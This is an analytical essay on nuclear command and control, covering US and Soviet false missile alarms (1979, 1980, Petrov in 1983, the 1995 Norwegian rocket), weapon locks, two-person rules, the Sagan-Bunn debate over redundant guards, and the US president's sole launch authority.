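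Sensor crews could report a fault, but otherwise they could only pass a signal on. A Pentagon duty officer could raise an alarm to the next level or hold it where it was. NORAD's commander could end it alone by judging that there was no threat. SAC's duty officer could send bomber crews to their aircraft on any sign of attack, but could not order them to attack. So one person could stop an alarm, but several had to pass it on before it reached the president. This is roughly the arrangement one would choose from the arithmetic, although nothing in the chain would have stopped a president who believed a false alarm.

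An alarm on 3 October 1979 shows how much discretion officers in the middle of the chain of command had. Odom (1979), *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memo to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski from his military assistant William Odom, describes Odom being put through to the conference at four in the morning. One of three West Coast radars had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine missile would land off Oregon. Technically, the Pentagon's duty officer should have started a higher-level call to Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but the staff considered it and decided to wait. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom found the experience "chilling" and wondered how to spend his remaining four or five minutes. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling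 out of orbit. The decision not to escalate, made four years before Petrov's by an officer whose name is not widely known, departed from procedure and was correct.

### The exercise data, 9 November 1979

Five weeks later NORAD's screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. Earlier false alarms had tended to look odd, but Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that this one had the unmistakable pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles. The warning also appeared at SAC and the Pentagon at the same moment, so it did not look like a local glitch.

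The warning looked real because it came from a simulation of a real attack. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and Wright repeats this. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion because NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the output somehow crossed into the live display. NORAD's investigators spent four months on the problem. In a covering letter held by the National Security Archive, their commander admitted that they could not reproduce the failure and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

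Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command forces in a nuclear war, but the president was not aboard. Missile crews went on alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the alert was at the highest level, while Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, citing the *New York Times*, says it was at a low level.

NORAD's staff called the radar sites, which had detected no missiles, and the satellites did not confirm an attack either. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to state that no attack was under way. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission*, a cable to the US mission at NATO, says that every command had identified the data as false in under six minutes. Both could be right if officers were sure before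 NORAD made its formal judgment, but State Department officials also had a reason to prefer the shorter figure, because they were worried about what the allies would think.

The alarm reached a threat assessment conference and went no higher. A State Department record shows that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to President Carter about the false alert and about reports that nobody had told Carter or his defence secretary. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, recounts in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then rang back to say 2,200, and that Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. The Archive's 2012 account places this story in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980. The June date fits the reported numbers better, because false displays on 3 June 1980 included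 2,020 land-based missiles and 200 from submarines.

### The faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other posts to check that its lines to them were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a failing 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos, so different posts received different numbers. NORAD staff could not see what their system was sending.

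*False Missile Alert* (Defense Department, 1980), a memo to President Carter from his defence secretary, Harold Brown, traces three alarms to the same piece of equipment. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds and nobody acted on it. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, later reconstructed the second from declassified records that disagree in places. The times below follow his *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023).

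| 3 June, Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200 |
| 02:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | With SAC's display clear, crews stop their engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
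| 02:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 02:39 | The Pentagon convenes a missile display conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD judges the data false |
| 02:49 | The Pentagon convenes a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD gives its formal "no" |
| 02:57 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its own alert a minute later |

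Shortly after 02:39 a display also showed 220 missiles that had already landed, which officers could check by noticing that they were alive.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system had worked, because "the human part correctly evaluated" what the electronics got wrong. They denied that the country had been close to nuclear war. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's audit office, GAO, says that the false messages nearly caused an international crisis. In 1985 GAO told Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These verdicts are compatible, because starting a bomber's engines when there is no attack is premature but still a long way from war.

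Officers gave the senators three reasons for disbelieving the later alarm: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the posts were receiving different numbers. The second and third needed human judgment, but both depended on the fault producing obviously wrong data. In November 1979 the pattern was convincing and the posts saw the same attack, so only the sensors contradicted it. The earlier alarm is therefore the better test of how much credit the people deserve, and the decisive evidence in that case came from radars and satellites.

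People still had to ask for that evidence and believe it. Podvig criticizes how slowly they did so in June 1980. Officers had direct sensor data showing no attack, yet they gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers. NORAD had said all clear at 02:28. By the senators' account, officers at every post were convinced that the data were wrong, and the Pentagon officer then called the threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous, since an officer who was convinced could have ended the matter. He thinks the officer followed the checklist rather than personal judgment, and the checklist had no entry for an officer who thought the display was broken and didn't know why.

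### Stanislav Petrov, 26 September 1983

The Soviet alarm came at a worse time. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise might be cover for an attack. The Soviet Union had also just added satellites, called Oko ("eye"), to its early-warning radars. The radars gave at most about 15 minutes' notice, and the satellites were supposed to extend this to about 30.

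Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was in command that night of the bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Oko satellites. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer and deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, who spent most of his time tuning Oko's programs and also took regular 12-hour shifts. Oko had gone into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, and he knew it had flaws.

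Shortly after midnight the system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, reconstruct the likely cause. The satellite was near the top of its orbit and viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which the designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But near the autumn equinox the sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lined up, and high clouds above the base probably reflected sunlight toward the satellite. To an infrared sensor, the reflections resembled the hot gas behind a missile.

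Petrov decided in less than five minutes that the alarm was false. His best-known reason was that the United States would open a war with a massive strike, not five missiles. He also distrusted the new system. The third reason usually given, including in *Physics Today*'s *Nuclear false alarm*, is that ground radar showed nothing. The lack of radar detections later confirmed his judgment, but it could hardly have been much evidence when he made it. *Nuclear false alarm* itself notes that the radars would have picked up real missiles only minutes later. If they gave 15 minutes' warning of a 30-minute flight, they could not have detected an attack in its first 15 minutes.

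Prospect's *How to save humanity from extinction* (2023) quotes Petrov as putting the chance of a real attack at 50-50 and adding, "I didn't want to be the one responsible for starting a third world war." That sounds more like unwillingness to start a war while unsure than a technical judgment that the warning was false, though his decision probably involved both.

Accounts also differ about what Petrov did. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says that he defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Forden and colleagues say that he took no action. But according to Podvig's later account, the computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and Petrov telephoned his superiors to insist that it was false. The magazine that reprinted the 2001 article likewise reports that the alert had already gone to the General Staff. If so,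 he could not stop the alarm and could only tell his superiors not to believe it.

This makes him less of a mutineer, since his centre's job was to validate satellite warnings and he gave his honest verdict. Contradicting the computer still took nerve, because Oko's designers were proud that computers rather than people made the assessment.

The official investigation did little to help Petrov. He believed that the investigators wanted a scapegoat because otherwise they would have to admit that the military had rushed flawed equipment into service. In 2001 he was living outside Moscow on a pension of about $55 a month. Recognition came late and mostly from abroad, including the Dresden Prize, which Roggeveen of Australia's Lowy Institute reported. He died on 19 May 2017, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. GBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War*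 (2017) notes that his death went unremarked until September.

### Would his report have started a war?

NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* says that Stanislav Petrov's decision not to report an attack may have prevented an all-out nuclear war. *Prospect* says that Soviet doctrine required an immediate counter-attack, and the Uehiro Centre thought that war would probably have followed if he had reported one. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, argued that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had heard that an attack was under way and had only a couple of minutes to decide.

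Podvig thinks all this wrongly assumes that the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning, as the United States did. On his account, Soviet forces were built to absorb a first strike and retaliate with whatever survived. During the 1980s they were moving toward an option to launch while an attack was still landing, but even that required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. A satellite alarm could at most have led the General Staff, with the political leaders, to issue a *preliminary command*, which would bring the missile forces to a state where they could retaliate. The five signals were reflections off clouds, so no explosions would have followed, and on this view the process would have stopped there.

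He adds that at least three levels of command stood above Petrov: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. He is certain that one of them would have recognised the mistake, but his evidence does not justify that certainty. If the officers at all three levels were looking at the same satellite data, their judgements would not have been independent, and Petrov's confirmation would have made the data seem more credible. The radars were the real check, because their readings did not depend on sunlight or Oko's software. Leaders who waited about a quarter of an hour would have had a radar reading and still had roughly 15 minutes left.

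The dispute is over whether Soviet leaders would have waited. Podvig has the better evidence about their plans, but plans do not settle Blair's point, which is about how frightened people behave. Roggeveen takes a middle position and supposes that the leaders would have consulted more than one source while believing they had only minutes to live. Retaliation on Petrov's word alone seems unlikely, given what Podvig reports about procedure. Still, Podvig concedes that nobody knows, and Petrov himself did not know, what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm or kept quiet.

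A preliminary command would also have been dangerous in itself, because the other side might have noticed it. After the American alarms, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether a US alert could show up in Soviet warning centres and set off a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive, one official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as America's.

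### The Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995

In 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from Andøya, on Norway's northern coast, to study the northern lights. Russian operators detected it on early-warning radar and thought it resembled a missile from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks before, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

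A missile launched from a submarine in those waters could have hit Moscow in perhaps ten to fifteen minutes. This alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal that connected him to his commanders, for the first time. Within minutes, further tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen. It is unclear how close Yeltsin was to any decision, since much of the story rests on his own brief remark and on later recollections.

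Petrov's best argument would have been little help in 1995. A single missile is a plausible way to blind the enemy's radars with a high-altitude explosion just before a massive attack, and analysts have suggested that Russian officers feared this. A second sensor could not have ruled out the rocket, which was real, but a satellite view of quiet American missile fields could have shown that nothing was following it. The Americans had faced a similar problem on 15 March 1980, when a Soviet submarine crew on a training exercise fired four missiles and the path of one appeared to reach toward the United States. That launch also led to a threat assessment conference. A few more minutes of tracking resolved the 1995 alarm, and a telephone call to the right radar station beforehand would have prevented it.

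### Another reader or another sensor

When a false alarm comes from a faulty instrument, a second sensor can be more informative than a second person reading the first one. Petrov's own estimate was a 50% chance that the attack was real. If a colleague had looked at the same screen and agreed that it showed missiles, the chance would still have been about 50%, because the colleague would have seen the same thing either way. But if enough time had passed for radar to detect a real attack, and it showed nothing, the chance would have fallen to 1%. This assumes, for illustration, that radar detects a real attack 99% of the time and shows nothing 99% of the time when there is none. Ten more officers reading the satellite display could not have lowered the chance that far, unless one of them knew something about the display that the others didn't, as Petrov did.

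The order in which sensors should detect an attack gives a further check on a warning. In June 1978 a computer error at one American radar set off a seven-minute threat assessment conference. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, explains that an attack seemed very unlikely from the start, because that radar was among the last that incoming missiles would reach and the earlier ones had reported nothing.

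Both countries changed their systems along these lines. The Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic in 1984 to watch the American missile fields from a second angle. This protects against reflections, but less against other causes of false infrared readings. SAC's duty officer had been required to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. After June 1980, the officer was told to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feed first under most conditions. Hart and Goldwater also advised keeping the command that judges whether an attack is happening separate from the one that responds to it.

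People reading separate sensors still share the same expectations. Wright notes that low tension in November 1979 made officers sceptical from the beginning, and they might have been readier to believe the same screens during a crisis. Podvig argues that if planners assume an attack could come at any minute, that assumption shapes the checklists and then what officers consider sound judgment. He adds that an AI assessment could be even harder to challenge if the people at NORAD did not know how the system had reached it. Even the senators worried that an enemy might feed in false data to cause confusion before a real strike. An officer trained to think that way can take a false alarm as a reason to be more afraid.

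SAC's conduct on 6 June 1980 suggests how strong such habits were. NORAD had put its computers back into the configuration of 3 June to find the fault, and the false missiles reappeared. Although everyone now knew that the system produced them, SAC sent its crews to their aircraft two minutes after the first display. NORAD formally reported within four minutes of that display that there was no attack, and the duty officers closed their conference. SAC stayed on alert for another 13 minutes.

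## Locks, custody and two-person crews in the US arsenal

The American bomber and missile crews who went on alert in 1979 and 1980 were not allowed to use their weapons without an order, and by then most of them could not have done so without codes from higher command. In the 1940s, before such codes existed, the United States kept the first atomic bombs from its military officers by having civilians store them.

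### Who kept the bombs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the bombs from the army to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), five civilians appointed by the president. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's history of American launch authority, puts the arsenal at 13 bombs in 1947.

The armed services wanted the weapons back from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In November 1947 General Brereton, who chaired the committee linking the services with the AEC, wrote that they needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready to use them. According to the Defense Department's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), much of the argument that followed was about competence. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. General Kenneth Nichols replied that the men who would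 use a weapon in battle had to have handled, assembled and repaired it first. In May 1948 Brereton's civilian successor proposed a compromise in which the services would get the stockpile and the AEC's scientists would have access to it.

In July, President Truman refused to give the military custody of the bombs. He told his defence secretary that he would not have "some dashing lieutenant colonel decide when would be the proper time to drop one". Six days later he told both the military and the civilians who stored the bombs that the bomb was not a military weapon, because it was used to wipe out women, children and unarmed people. He also had the practical reason that the bombs had no locks, so anyone who had one could set it off. Because civilians stored them, an officer who wanted to start an atomic war would first have had to get another organisation to hand over a bomb.

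This safeguard hardly affected readiness in the late 1940s, because the Strategic Air Command (SAC) expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war and had time to collect bombs from the AEC. By 1957 SAC was planning on two hours and the Soviet Union had its own bomb, so the case for instant access was much stronger. Custody passed to the military in stages, and by 1959 the Defense Department had full custody of every weapon dispersed to its own storage sites. It eventually had thousands of weapons at hundreds of places around the world.

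### Permission in advance

Moving the weapons closer to the forces did not help if the order to use them never arrived. In the 1950s the United States had almost no early warning and no reliable way to send a president's order to distant units. President Eisenhower asked his advisers whether a commander would not use every weapon he had if his radar showed enemy bombers about to attack him.

Eisenhower used *predelegation*, giving subordinates permission in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. In April 1956 he let air-defence forces use them against bombers attacking the United States. By 1959 he had extended this permission to certain commanders facing a major attack, if they could not reach the president or had no time to. He worried about giving them too much latitude and was closely involved in drafting the instructions.

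Predelegation increases the number of people who can independently start a nuclear attack, and it does so when communications have failed and each commander knows least. A commander who hears nothing from Washington might conclude that it has been destroyed, much as a submerged Soviet captain in 1962 might have concluded that war had begun. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could start a "thermonuclear holocaust" on his own initiative. Kennedy left the predelegation instructions in place.

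Another set of standing orders, codenamed Furtherance, called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, regardless of which of them had attacked. In October 1968, every adviser at a meeting with President Johnson recommended revising these orders. Johnson removed parts of the automatic response and told commanders to respond to a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

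Later presidents withdrew most of the remaining permissions as warning systems and communications improved. According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal permission appears to have ended in 1992. It had allowed NORAD's commander to use low-yield weapons against an attack if repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders failed.

### Locks for weapons in allied hands

American control was weakest in Europe, where NATO allies flew aircraft and manned missiles armed with American warheads. The law required Americans to keep custody of the warheads until fighting began. In late 1960 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, inspected 15 installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. They described the custody there as "fictional". Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who advised the committee, later recalled a single young American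 sentry guarding loaded aircraft.

Testimony published by the National Security Archive shows that the committee had already asked Agnew and another scientist, John Foster, to study a "permissive link", and that the inspectors recommended electronic devices to improve custody. By 1 May 1962, the date of a *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy*, Kennedy had decided to resume dispersing weapons to allied forces without waiting for the devices. In June he ordered locks fitted in "Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO", which Interhack's *National Security Action Memorandum 160* reproduces.

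According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, the permissive action link that officials proposed in 1962 was an electro-mechanical lock that kept the weapon from working until someone entered a preset number. The weapon's guards do not know the number. A higher headquarters holds it and sends it with the order for the crew to enter. Later models disable the weapon after too many wrong entries.

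*The secret code is 00000000*, a note by a computer scientist who studied the locks, explains why it matters that the lock sits inside the bomb's tamper-resistant casing (Bellovin, 2004). A bomb also has safety devices that wait for signs of a real flight, which for a missile warhead are strong acceleration, then free fall, then deceleration and heat. Those signals come from outside the casing, so a thief could presumably fake them. Getting past the lock is supposed to be far harder. In a talk the same year, Bellovin (2004) quoted a weapons designer who compared it to taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end.

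A lock also adds independence that extra guards cannot, because the person with the code is somewhere else and sees different information. Ten guards at one base can all be overrun or deceived together, or can all join the same plot. But the weapon is useless if the person with the code is dead or cut off when a real order is due, which is why much of the military disliked the locks.

### Two people in a bunker, a submarine and a vault

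Two officers staff each underground Minuteman missile launch centre. When an order arrives, each officer decodes it, and they check it against codes in a safe that neither can open alone. They enter the unlock code that came with the order, then turn their launch switches together. The switches are too far apart for one person to work both. Turning them counts as one vote, and a second crew in another centre normally has to vote as well. If only one crew votes, the missiles wait for a set time, during which any other crew can cancel the launch. The design therefore normally requires more people to launch the missiles than to cancel a launch.

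The launch rules make it hard for officers to block a genuine order they think is wrong. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, pointed out that five crews share control of 50 missiles and any two crews can launch them, even if the other three refuse. Suppose each officer independently has a one-in-five chance of refusing. Both members of a crew then comply 64% of the time, and at least two of the five crews comply 94% of the time. If a launch instead required four such people in sequence to comply, it would go ahead 41% of the time. Blocking an authorised launch takes at least four people in four centres, none of whom can see what the others are doing, while an unauthorised launch normally takes four people in two centres.

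On a ballistic-missile submarine, officers authenticate the order in pairs, and the captain and the weapons officer each control something needed for launch. Since 1997, a launch has also required a code from outside the submarine. Before then, Knight-Boyle notes, a crew that had lost contact with its commanders still had the technical ability to launch. So for about 35 years after Kennedy's order, the most survivable American weapons relied on the crew's discipline and on the number of men who had to cooperate.

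Storage sites have *no-lone zones*, where nobody may be alone with a weapon. Both people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Sometimes the two parties belong to different organisations. As late as 1969, the National Guard manned more than half of the active air-defence units in the continental United States. Guardsmen were not Defense Department employees and could not have custody of nuclear warheads, so a separate detachment at each nuclear site controlled access to the plug that armed them.

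Locks, custody rules and two-person crews limit who can carry out a nuclear launch. They help a crew confirm that a launch order is authentic, but the president can give a valid order without anyone else's agreement.

### How well the controls have worked

Nobody is known to have detonated an American nuclear weapon without authority, but this is only weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of such a detonation had been 3.7% every year, there would still have been a 5% chance of getting through 80 years without one. The record also doesn't show which safeguard was responsible, because there were no unauthorised detonations in the years before locks were introduced, or on the submarines that went without them until 1997.

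Some locks may have provided no protection in practice. In 2004 Blair wrote that SAC had set the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and kept it there until 1977. In the early 1970s, he said, his checklist required him to confirm that nobody had dialled in anything else. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman missile. Read literally, this does not contradict Blair, because no crew has ever enabled one for a wartime launch.

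Bellovin thought that Blair had confused two devices, because a permissive action link is part of the warhead, while the Minuteman code controlled the missile's launch. But he was not surprised by Blair's claim that the code was set to all zeros, because the Pentagon feared that a lock would fail at the wrong moment. In his view, the warhead locks were meant to protect weapons from capture and from allies, not to restrain American launch officers, although he said they also solved the problem of a desperate junior officer with a battlefield weapon. If Blair was right, the distant holder of the code could not prevent a launch by withholding it, and the only remaining safeguards were the crews' two-person rule and the need for a second vote.

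Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, writes that when a safeguard gets in the way of the job, the most dedicated workers will defeat it, for example by propping locked doors open with waste baskets. Twice in 2013 the Air Force caught missile launch officers doing much the same, leaving a blast door open against the rules while a crewmate slept. In early 2014 it suspended about 90 officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, nearly half of the launch force there, over cheating on proficiency tests. Such cheating weakens the two-person check because both officers in a crew may have learned the same leaked answers.

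In the worst known lapse, airmen in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing of a B-52 in August 2007 in place of unarmed ones, and the crew flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours. Several teams should have checked the missiles along the way. The navigator inspected only those under the other wing, which were unarmed.

### Sagan on the dangers of redundancy

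After the September 2001 attacks, many experts told Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, and Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his examples at length.

One is common-mode failure, which he illustrates with aircraft engines. A second engine can keep a plane flying if the first stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. Sagan supposes that 40% of engine failures destroy the plane. If failures are rare, then compared with a single-engine plane, a plane with two engines is about 20% less likely to crash from engine trouble, one with three is about 20% more likely, and one with four is about 60% more likely. Boeing used a similar analysis when it gave its 777 two engines.

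Adding an engine is worse than adding an officer who reads the same misleading display as the other three, because the officer adds almost no protection while the engine adds a new source of disaster. An extra guard can help stop intruders, but he also has access that he could misuse. Suppose each guard independently has a 0.5% chance of secretly working for an attacker, and any one traitor could defeat the whole system. With twenty guards, the chance of at least one traitor would be 9.5%.

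Sagan told Stanford News in *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* that every US military service has had a spy, a dangerous leaker or a terrorist in its ranks. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* gives the example of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, who kept Sikh bodyguards after ordering a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists in June 1984. Two of the bodyguards shot her that October. A rule requiring two guards to agree would not have saved her, because both had the same grievance.

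Sagan's second reason is shirking. Unlike redundant engines, guards know about one another and may leave the work to others. Norman adds the case of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the design. The B-52 flight three years later also fits the pattern, although carelessness could explain it even if nobody was relying on the other checks.

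The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take bigger risks. Sagan says laws requiring child-proof caps on aspirin bottles led to more child poisonings because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets. The night before, four senior managers at the company that made the booster had supported a delay. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of a second O-ring behind the first, but the cold disabled both.

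Sagan's reading of *Challenger* is contested. The official inquiry put much of the blame on pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to treat warning signs as normal. All three explanations could be partly true, but the fact that the managers changed their minds is good evidence that the backup influenced their decision.

Nuclear locks may have had a similar effect. They made each weapon harder to misuse, which allowed commanders to keep it somewhere more dangerous. Bellovin says the locks appealed to the Pentagon because it could then place battlefield weapons near the West German border, where a Soviet invasion might quickly overrun them.

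### Bunn's reply

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another and added other ways a larger force could go wrong. Existing guards may work overtime to exhaustion, or managers in a hurry may skimp on background checks and training. But he argued that these problems show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought. They don't show that adding guards is useless, and Sagan had not claimed that they did.

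Adding guards can also make each guard more effective. Some guards at American power plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to lose. They might stay and fight if their force were large enough to win. A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule (Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule), and it can survive a traitor. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the force is in serious trouble, but one traitor among twenty guards makes little difference. This counters the engine example, in which a single bad component always destroys the plane.

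Bunn's most damaging criticism is of how Sagan's model calculates shirking. In the model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried lowering it by a proportion instead. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job.

| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 |
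|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | 99.8% |

In the first version, two guards are best and six are useless. In the last, effectiveness rises until there are about 15 guards, although the gains become tiny well before that, and then declines very slowly. Nobody has measured which curve is right, and it probably varies between sites. Bunn finds the subtractive version less plausible because experienced organisations around the world use large guard forces, which they would be unlikely to do if six guards were worth nothing. This argument seems right about the collapse to zero, but it is weaker against a gentle decline, which those organisations might not notice.

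### A simulated guard force

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tests Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. An earlier conference version, which includes the equations, begins with eight guards at two facilities that need ten. Managers notice the shortfall gradually over about six months and hire guards in proportion to it as long as the budget allows.

In the model's common-mode failure case, supervisors can properly watch ten guards, each with a 0.05% chance of being an infiltrator. With twelve guards and the same supervision, that chance rises to 1%. Infiltrators make the attackers stronger, so managers see security falling and hire more guards, which makes the guards even harder to watch. Security improves at first, then declines before reaching the target.

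Shirking alone did not cause a reversal. When a site has 20% more guards than it needs, each works at 70% effectiveness, so the force has only 84% of the strength required. But effectiveness never drops below 55% in the model, so hiring enough guards makes up the loss. The site then has many more guards than it should need, which makes infiltration worse when the simulation includes both effects.

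Overcompensation alone did not cause a reversal either. Managers who felt secure opened additional dangerous facilities, which offset the benefit of the new guards. No matter how weak the attackers were at the start, managers kept expanding until infiltration could tip the system into decline. Ghaffarzadegan counts two of Sagan's three hypotheses as supported, those about common-mode failure and shirking, although shirking is supported only as a source of waste and an aggravating factor.

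These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Shirking alone can't defeat the guards because of the 55% floor, but it could have under Sagan's subtractive rule. Infiltration causes a collapse because hiring grows faster than supervision. When Ghaffarzadegan let supervision grow with the guard force, security rose to the target and stayed there.

Bunn suggested a way to replace both sets of assumptions with real figures. American nuclear sites already stage mock attacks with weapons like those used in laser tag, and the organisers could vary the number of defenders. He wanted outsiders to design the tests, because guard forces are unlikely to take seriously the idea that their own members shirk. Even then, guards who know they are being tested have less reason to leave the work to someone else.

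## The US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike

The US president has *sole authority* to order a nuclear strike, which means no one else has to consent, even if every adviser objects. The arsenal's locks and two-person crews do not restrain the president, and the strike does not have to be a response to an attack. In a poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

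### From preventing use to enabling it

President Truman had little to do with the order to bomb Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, drafted it in July 1945, and the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it. Under the order, the air force was to drop the first bomb on one of four cities after about 3 August, and more as soon as they were ready. Truman could have stopped this but didn't, and Groves later called the president's part "one of noninterference".

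On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready for the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, wrote back by hand: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." Japan had just offered to surrender, and Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

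Marshall's note added the president to those who controlled the bomb's use. The air force had been free to keep dropping bombs under its standing order, but now it also needed his consent. The National Security Council made this general policy on 16 September 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, when it adopted the conclusions of the paper NSC-30. These left the decision to use atomic weapons in a war to the "Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required".

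In 1943 President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that neither the United States nor Britain would use atomic weapons against a third party without the other's consent. This gave Britain a veto over American use until the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the arrangement. In late 1950, after Truman said he was actively considering using the bomb in Korea, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to ask for a written promise of consultation. Truman stated only that he wished to keep Attlee informed. Later agreements with Britain and NATO promised consultation only if circumstances or time allowed.

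By then the reason for the policy was changing. Soviet bombers and then missiles cut the time for a decision to minutes, and officials came to defend sole authority as the fastest way to retaliate. Kennedy, however, told Denmark's foreign minister in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have this power, and that history had given it to him. As later presidents withdrew Eisenhower's advance permissions, the power returned to the president alone. The Defense Department reaffirmed sole authority in a 2024 report to Congress.

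Truman's fear of overeager generals is a reason to require the president's consent for a nuclear strike, but not to make that consent sufficient. The need for a fast response is a reason to make it sufficient, but only when enemy missiles may already be on their way, so neither justification is a good reason to let one person start a nuclear war.

### How an order reaches the missiles

A nuclear order can begin with the military waking the president or the president waking the military, as Peter Feaver puts it. The steps that follow are nearly the same in either case.

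| Step | What happens | Who can question or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or initiative | Sensors report an attack, or the president contacts a command centre | Officers can judge a warning false, but nobody screens the president's own call |
| Conference | Advisers and commanders join, and the president considers strike options | Anyone present can object, but the president can ignore them or leave them out |
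| Authentication | The president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit" | The command centre can reject a caller who fails the check |
| Message | The command centre encodes the order and sends it to the forces | Senior officers there, and the head of Strategic Command, can ask for reasons and must refuse an illegal order |
| Execution | Crews check the codes and launch | Crews can reject a message that fails the check, but cannot see the reasons for a valid one |

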